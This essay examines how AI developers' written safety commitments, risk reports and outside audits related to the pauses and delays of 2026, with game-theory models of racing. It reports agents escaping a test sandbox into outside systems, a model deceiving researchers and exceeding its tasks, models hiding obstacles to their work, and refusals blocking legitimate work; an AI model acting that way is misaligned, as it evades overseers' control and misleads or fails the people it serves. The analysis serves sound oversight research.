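A company that changes a rule in advance, as Anthropic did with its general promise to pause, never appears on a list of violations. Perversely, deleting a promise can raise the company's compliance score. Suppose a company called Larkfield has made ten promises and is about to break one, which is to delay a model until its weights are secure. If it releases the model anyway, it has kept nine promises out of ten and scores 90 per cent. If it deletes the promise the week before, it has kept nine out of nine and scores 100 per cent, even though the model comes out on the same day. Deleting the promise is more honest than breaking it quietly, since customers and staff can read the new version and object, but it also ends any prospect that the old promise will delay the next model.

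Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, included the rewritten policy and the compliance framework in a list of nine reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. He said the compliance framework had no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in October 2026, in an exchange reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei defended the two documents as necessary for flexibility and conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the other items better. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, including its support for SB 53, its strict filters on biology and its delay of Mythos.

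Amodei's list is a fair reply to the charge that Anthropic sacrifices nothing for safety, but a weaker one to doubts about the value of commitments. Strict filters and support for a law may show that a company's leaders care about risk, but people want a written commitment in case those leaders change their minds or acting on their concern becomes too expensive. If the leaders can rewrite the commitment when that happens, outsiders still have to trust them.

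### Are the disclosures good enough to base a release on?

Anthropic's risk reports now serve much of the purpose that its old rule did, so their quality matters more. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet audit such documents in the ordinary sense. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies report alignment test scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

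METR has come closest to an audit. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

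The reason for their agreement matters for later releases. If a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that argument stops applying when the company trains a more capable one. An argument based on good monitoring could still hold, at least for a while. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, METR (2025) also agreed that the risk was low, partly because of that model's limited capabilities and partly because of experience with earlier models.

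Evidence of such limits is also getting harder to produce. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the company's report for security specialists, points out that Anthropic's models now do too well on its best task-based tests of AI research ability for those tests to show what the models can't do. In its report, the company also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

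Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without wider access to the company. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say that its feedback changed none of their conclusions. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than a careful reader would infer from the public evidence.

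An earlier review had found more basic faults. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of how people used Claude Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of that model or any weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) objected that the survey's questions were too coarse, its framing was poor, and its sample was so small that it mattered that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had accumulated since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

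That evidence was reassuring, but some of it existed only because the model was already out, so nobody could have used it to decide whether to release the model.

Giving reviewers more access solves part of the problem. Anthropic supplied extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is sensible and arguably even concerns safety, since publishing the details could speed up a race. But readers still have to take METR's word, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

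Companies do not always know whether their own safeguards are working. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the coverage of its classifiers, which led it to revise its past assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anyone checking Anthropic's compliance during those months would have found no fault, because the company sincerely believed it was running the classifiers as promised. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses other lapses disclosed in Anthropic's report. In one, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. In another, Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these lapses, and a company that disclosed less would appear to have a better record.

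Preparing for an outside review can turn up mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some relevant transcripts, which the company found in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

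All this scrutiny came after Fable 5's public release in June 2026. Anthropic published the risk report covering Mythos 5, Fable 5's less restricted counterpart, on 14 August, and METR's reviews followed on 20 October and 5 November. If METR had concluded in October that the risk was unacceptable, the public would already have been using Fable 5 for about four months.

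## When has a model been held back?

Companies have sometimes held models back on their own judgment. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive writing. It published a small version at once, larger ones over the following months and the full model in November. It had no written threshold for this decision, and some researchers suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI also said it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer between the end of training and the release in March 2023, a period in which it launched ChatGPT with an older model. Its engineers were also finishing the GPT-4 product during those months, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the delay was for safety.

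The delays of 2026 are easier to study, because the companies announced them and gave some of the dates.

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon allowed code to run again with restrictions, then decided job by job what could resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning also happened around this time.

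On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company invoked its Preparedness Framework the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level, and calls this the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

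The dates indicate that the threshold in the written rule did not trigger the two-week pause. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August and described it in the past tense. If it lasted a full two weeks, it began by 4 August, at least two days before the finding about Astra, though early test results may already have worried the company. OpenAI later wrote that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and gave it time to harden its training infrastructure.

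The restrictions that followed are easier to attribute to the framework. From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, because of the finding. On 18 August, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work first in the queue. The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until 28 August. If that hold began with the two-week pause, it lasted at least 24 days. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, when it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. The rollout began two days later.

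OpenAI acknowledged delaying "parts of Astra's development and release", but it is hard to say by how much. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the launch date had been unclear before the pause. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay, so the company evidently had a date in mind, but the public never learned it. Fortune reported that work on customer-facing products continued throughout the pause.

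### A second pause and a cancelled model

On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites during the summer. Hours later, it said it had paused training of its latest models, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report published by KQED. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future.

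The timing suggests that the government websites were the reason. OpenAI later gave a different reason, which was that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Jakarta Post, 2026). Both may have mattered, since a company that has just admitted to one set of incidents can't easily play down another.

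The pause lasted about six days. It covered reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's most advanced models, and both resumed on 1 October, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. OpenAI did not announce the resumption until 23 October, when it also said that it had barred internet access for frontier training, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported. For those three weeks, the public had little reason to think that the pause was over.

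The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. If these already existed on 1 October, OpenAI had felt confident enough to resume while its systems still had vulnerabilities that outsiders could find. A company can more easily keep a promise to wait until it is confident than one that requires a reviewer's agreement.

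OpenAI also released new models within days of pausing, but apparently before the pause rather than after it. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote on Tuesday 29 September that GPT-6 Sol and Luna had come out the week before. The pause began at the end of that week, so the launch almost certainly came first. The launch is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI paused in name only, although having new products on sale must have made a week without training easier to accept.

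During the pause, the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to press accounts that Gangwar summarises, the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called this a delay. That is fair for the product line, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, but GPT-6.1 Astra was never released to the public.

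OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, a detail outsiders don't usually know. If GPT-6.2 was its replacement, customers waited up to two months for a better Astra. The safety gain is less clear. In its November announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks but, in two tests, more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Because OpenAI compared the new models with the one already on sale, the results don't show how far it fixed the problems in the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

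"The bar" might have been the Preparedness Framework, which requires a model with Astra's hacking abilities to have safeguards against its own unauthorised actions. Those safeguards are hard to vouch for when the model tries to deceive its testers. But businesses would also hesitate to buy an agent that disobeys instructions and opens applications without permission, so OpenAI could have cancelled the model for commercial reasons.

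On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, as an aspiration. OpenAI had already stopped training twice by then, so its practice was ahead of its written rules.

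### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay, but press reports disagreed about what was being delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company was postponing a public release by six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, described a delay in training. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) referred to a release in its headline and to training in its text.

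*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Amodei's essay, in which he writes that Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay was to training, so there was no finished product to withhold.

The mistake is understandable, because the essay also describes two other kinds of delay. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that catch misuse, which pushed back some launches. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson quotes both passages but treats these delays as part of the six weeks. Amodei gave no dates or model names for the two decisions, so they are hard to check, though they may have cost the company more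 than the widely reported delay.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic delayed training mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if the work has not gone well enough by January. Nolan reported weekend rumours that the company had found a way to use AI to break encryption, but Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts thought they were overblown.

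Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, Anthropic gave up almost half of such a lead. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic now makes as much progress in six weeks as it did in twelve weeks then.

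Anthropic will recover some of that loss, because its researchers can spend the six weeks improving their methods and data, and the delayed run may produce a better model. The transfer of staff may therefore slow the company more than the delay, because those people will not go back when the six weeks end, in January if all goes well. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that build and run its models, to alignment, security and related work indefinitely, and it was moving more than 100 others.

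Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the delay. Under version 3.4, Anthropic commits to a delay only in two situations that depend on competitors, and Amodei presented this delay as a new decision to hold the company to a higher standard. The policy may still have influenced that decision. On 10 November, Anthropic had stated that it met the threshold for automating AI research, which requires work on security and alignment, among other things. Anthropic was free to train its next model while doing that work, but chose to do some of it first.

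Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the month when the next training run should have begun.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with international agreement. The six-week delay is far shorter than that, but it is the longest delay to a training run in the 2026 record.

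### When the date stays and the model or the audience changes

Developers have more often released a model on schedule with restrictions than held it back. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the clearest case of a developer acting on an if-then commitment. The company could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, so it applied its ASL-3 standard as a precaution, with new filters and tighter security. The commitment limited what users could get from the model, but there is no public evidence that it changed the launch date.

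Other restrictions have concerned hacking. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and the general public first got a model of that class in June, when Fable 5 came out. OpenAI similarly restricted the use of GPT-6 Astra for advanced security work, allowing it first for a small group of testers and later for users of Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defenders. Ordinary users got a model that refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

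A company that publishes a model's weights can't rely on filters around the model, because anyone who downloads it can leave them out. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, instead removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026 and whose weights it published on 4 November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33, so the removal reduced the gain from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth. Moonshot was not among the twelve companies with published safety frameworks that METR counted in December 2025, so a developer can evidently make this kind of sacrifice without one.

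| Case | Trigger | What stopped or changed | How long | Written commitment | What users got meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out help with weapons | Answers about weapons; security of the weights | No known delay | Yes | The model, with filters |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking ability | General release | Until a similar model in June | No | Access for selected partners |
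| OpenAI's summer pause, 2026 | Hugging Face incident, then the finding about Astra | Some training and internal use | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | Yes, from 7 August | Existing products, then GPT-6 Astra from 3 September |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical hacking ability | Access to advanced security functions | Gradual widening after launch | Yes | The model, with stricter refusals |
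| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | A research model's limited internet access | Training and internal use of the strongest models | About six days | None known | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, launched that week |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Disobedience and deception in tests | Release | Permanent; GPT-6.2 followed in November | Unclear | GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Wish for better security and alignment | Pre-training | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | No | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
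| Anthropic's other delays, 2026 | Weak misuse filters; unfinished testing and monitoring | General release of some models; full internal use of one | Undisclosed | None known | Earlier models |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Risk of misuse for hacking | Training data | No known delay | None known | The full model, then its weights |

### What caused the delays?

Incidents are the best explanation for the timing of OpenAI's two training pauses, both of which came soon after a model gained access it should not have had. But an incident alone is not enough to make a company pause. Axios reported in August that every major developer had recently disclosed cyber incidents, but only OpenAI had paused work. Anthropic said at the time that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause. OpenAI's incident was also more conspicuous, because its agents had broken into a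 well-known company.

One can also see these pauses as repairs. Even a company with no fear of catastrophe would want to fix research computers that let a model reach the internet, since that fault had exposed other companies' systems and might expose its own secrets. It would also have legal reasons, and California sued OpenAI over the break-in. So the pauses don't by themselves show that an executive's warnings about catastrophic risk influence what the company does. The hold on the largest run is better evidence of that, because OpenAI delayed it to gather evidence of alignment from smaller tests, which goes beyond fixing a security flaw.

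Without the Preparedness Framework, the two-week pause would probably still have gone ahead. OpenAI would also have had to secure its research systems after the incident, and Astra was partly waiting for that work. August therefore resembles the Larkfield case in which the filter and the repair both took until 27 May, so removing only one would have made no difference. The framework's separate contribution was probably the extra monitoring of Astra, the stricter rules for Astra work and faster disclosure to the public. These may have delayed the launch by days or weeks, but we can't confirm that without the company's internal schedule.

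OpenAI resisted the idea that it was merely reacting, telling reporters that the new safeguards were part of a broader tightening of standards as models grew more capable, according to Axios. Both explanations are plausible for August, since Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face incident but itself gave the company reason to worry.

Political pressure was building at the same time. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, discussed OpenAI's restrictions on Astra alongside lawmakers' calls for action after the summer's incidents, including a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. The September pause came within hours of an embarrassing disclosure about government websites. Pressure may well have determined when OpenAI announced that pause and how broad it was, but OpenAI also had a real fault to fix.

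No known incident explains Anthropic's delay, so the main alternatives to Amodei's own account are pressure and a wish for publicity. Nolan described several safety researchers who had broken with the company, a coalition that had declared it not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days later, in an essay that also called for legislation, and the share price rose. Amodei is fairly open about wanting the delay to be noticed. He thinks Anthropic should show "by example that responsible practices are possible" so that competitors copy them, which they can do only if they know about the delay.

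A sincere decision can also be good publicity, so it is more useful to ask whether Anthropic gave something up by delaying. It did if the computers, data and staff were ready in November. If a shortage of chips would have pushed the run into January anyway, Anthropic gave up nothing by announcing the delay. The staff transfers are harder to fake. METR and other evaluators now working inside the company with employee-like access could in principle check both the transfers and whether the run was ready in November.

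Holden Karnofsky doubted that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy of this kind, and the year's events are mostly consistent with his doubt. Companies did slow down on their own, but mainly after incidents or because their leaders made new decisions. A written rule may have lengthened a training delay in only one case, Astra's, and there the rule's effect is hard to separate from that of an incident.

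### Does a late release matter if staff already use the model?

Most of the restrictions above kept a model from the public while leaving it available inside the company. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones that had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe.

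The July incident shows that Anthropic is right about internal use. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test inside the company, so postponing a public launch would not have prevented it. Withholding a model does protect against misuse by outsiders, such as a customer who wants help with an attack, but it leaves the public with a poor idea of what the companies can already do. With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff were more than three months ahead of the public.

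A late release may not delay the next model. Suppose Larkfield finishes a model on 1 March and its researchers start using it that day to write code and run experiments. The successor can be ready on the same date whether the public gets the current model in April or July. A July release might even bring the successor sooner, because chips that would have served customers are free for research. Lost sales would tend to delay it by leaving less money for the next training run, but that effect takes longer to appear.

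Anthropic plans a trial in which it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei has proposed that the law require a longer version of this wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for a significantly more powerful model.

Even a wait of this kind costs less time than its length suggests, because researchers keep working with the older model. If the new model makes them *s* times as fast as the old one, and their speed is what limits progress, then

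delay to the next model = length of the wait × (1 − 1/*s*)

If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait delays its successor by 14 × (1 − 1/1.5), or a little under five days. If it doubles the speed, the delay is seven days. The delay is shorter if chips rather than researchers are the bottleneck. The wait may be more valuable for testing than for slowing development, since a model that behaves badly has less chance to influence its successor before someone notices.

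Stopping all internal use is a stronger measure because researchers can't use the model for any purpose. OpenAI's September pause, which lasted about six days, came closest to this.

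## Why would a developer that believes its own warnings keep going?

Most of the delays in 2026 lasted days or weeks, and the companies then continued building stronger models. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) considered agents that behaved as badly as those that attacked Hugging Face but were more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of them could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His company released two new models in November. He may still have meant what he wrote, because competition can push a developer to go ahead even when it believes its own warnings.

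### A race between two developers

Suppose Larkfield has one rival, Northmere, and each must either wait until its safeguards are ready or rush. If both wait, each gets 0. If Northmere rushes alone, it gains 10 in business but faces an expected loss of 4 from a possible catastrophe, so it gets 6. Larkfield loses 6 in business and faces the same expected loss of 4, so it gets −10. If both rush, neither gets ahead and each gets −4.

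| | Northmere waits | Northmere rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield waits | 0 each | Larkfield −10, Northmere 6 |
| Larkfield rushes | Larkfield 6, Northmere −10 | −4 each |

Larkfield's managers do better by rushing, whatever Northmere does. They get 6 instead of 0 if Northmere waits, and −4 instead of −10 if it rushes. Northmere's managers reason the same way, so both companies rush and get −4, although both would have preferred that they both wait and get 0. Warning the public doesn't change the managers' decisions, because they have already included the catastrophe in these payoffs.

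A penalty for rushing, such as a fine, lost customers or the resignation of valuable staff, can change the companies' choice. Any penalty above 6 makes waiting the better choice whether or not the rival rushes. With a penalty of 7, for example, rushing alone earns −1 instead of the 0 from waiting, and rushing alongside a rival earns −11 instead of the −10 from waiting while the rival rushes. With a penalty below 6, the companies earn less but still rush.

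Believing in a greater danger can also make both companies willing to wait, but only if each is confident that the other will. If the expected loss is 12 instead of 4, Larkfield gets −2 by rushing alone, so it would rather wait as long as Northmere waits. But if Northmere rushes, Larkfield gets −12 by rushing and −18 by waiting, so it rushes too.

Anthropic has described its position in roughly these terms, in an essay discussed in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company with the second set of payoffs would follow through, while one with the first set would be tempted to cheat. A pause would need verification partly because outsiders can't see which set a company has. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked all developers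 to pause large training runs for six months, offered no verification. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused.

The example also assumes that once Northmere is rushing, Larkfield adds no danger by joining in. If joining in raised Larkfield's expected loss by more than 6, Larkfield should wait, even alone. Much of the dispute about Anthropic's strategy is about how much danger one more developer at the frontier adds or removes.

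### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by lowering *s*.

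A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance when

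*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams therefore mean less safety. A team with many rivals probably won't win, so it has little to lose by making its own victory more dangerous.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ = 2 and *e* = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
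| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the danger because a leader who sees a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, the level of hostility between rivals. If *e* is 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Less hostile rivals take fewer risks, and halving *e* cuts the 42 per cent risk in the table to 23 per cent.

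The results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and µ is large, adding teams can make the race slightly safer, since only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. If both µ and enmity are low, the race can also be safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own.

The danger comes from disclosing information about capability, such as test scores or the speed of a company's research. METR's published estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier gave rivals a measure of how fast they would have to move to keep up. Descriptions of safeguards and reports of incidents can instead help companies check on each other, which they must do if each will wait only when the other waits. Risk reports contain both kinds of information. The danger of revealing capabilities gives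 some support to Anthropic's decision to redact parts of METR's October assessment.

The model's percentages are not forecasts, and several of its assumptions fail for today's companies. It describes one race with one winner, but real developers release several models a year and can sometimes repair a mistake, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident. In the model, precautions always slow a team down, but Anthropic said that better guardrails let it release Fable 5 sooner. In its safest case, teams know nothing about their own capability, but a developer that didn't test its models couldn't tell which safeguards they need. The model is more useful for showing that a narrow lead is dangerous if the leader knows how narrow it is.

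### Does it help to have a careful company in front?

Anthropic's defence is that a careful company makes the others more careful, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they compete with it for staff who care about safety. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them about it. If Anthropic stopped alone, it would lose this influence and another company would take the lead.

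There is some evidence that practices spread this way. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies have added comparable filters for biological weapons. But governments were pressing for safety commitments at the time, so its rivals might have written frameworks anyway.

More recently, in his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei says the accord recommended steps similar to his, but it did nothing to slow anyone down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms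 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Amodei admits that under this strategy, a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. Nobody has measured whether the extra care from that influence outweighs the extra speed.

Critics object that this reasoning would excuse any speed. In the example, Larkfield does better by 6 if it rushes alongside Northmere, whether the expected loss is 4 or 400. Felstead observes that each developer might also believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, though they can't all be right. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

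Amodei's change of mind is a partial answer. He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn so little from the models of the time. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he favoured slowing down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of what OpenAI's agents had done. His reasoning can therefore lead him to support a slower pace, but his promise to stop if safe AI proved impossible is harder to test, because outsiders can't tell what evidence would convince him.

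His figures also weaken the argument about rivals. American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, he said in the announcement reported by the Associated Press. Anthropic's six-week delay uses up 12 to 23 per cent of a lead that size. Fear of China therefore can't explain why American companies don't jointly slow down somewhat more, though rivalry among them might.

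China matters more for the longer slowdown that Amodei wants. In September he hoped for "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment, which is more than the whole American lead. He would therefore need a longer lead or China's cooperation, and he proposes to seek both by keeping export controls on chips while pursuing talks. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate. If the talks failed, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. His plan better accounts for how short the American lead is, but a pause that failed to persuade China would use up some of that lead.

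### Are the warnings marketing?

A more cynical explanation is that companies issue warnings because they are good for business. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. An executive who says a product could soon take over the internet is also telling customers it is extremely powerful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. The sale raised $81 billion. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its training delay. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster.

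A related charge is that the companies want regulation that would hurt their competitors more than themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made this case after Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If the tests cost $20 million, they would take 0.2 per cent of a $10 billion budget but 10 per cent of a $200 million one. The threshold would exempt small companies, but a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders would have to pay.

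The same proposal would let the government block Anthropic's own models if they posed unacceptable risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. A company with the most capable models would probably face such a decision before its rivals. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for this, although it might accept the risk if it expected its models to pass.

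Some of the warnings would also make poor marketing. Trent recounts that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and said that the people building these systems sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Someone who gives up a well-paid job is unlikely to be trying to promote the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, before he had a company to promote.

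On balance, the warnings look sincere, and they also benefit the companies. TheKPI of sincerity aside, the claim that they are marketing better predicts which sacrifices a company will accept. Anthropic has held back a model and postponed a training run, and Amodei says the company has given up revenue and parts of its lead at many points. But Karpf says it was still ahead in September. There is no clear public case of a developer losing the lead because it accepted a delay.

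### Trying to slow down together

If no company wants to slow down alone, the obvious solution is an agreement to slow down together. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people signed an open letter from AI company employees in support of coordination. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, they argued that companies might be close to automating AI research and that competitive pressure kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace. None of them promised to slow down, so signing required little of them.

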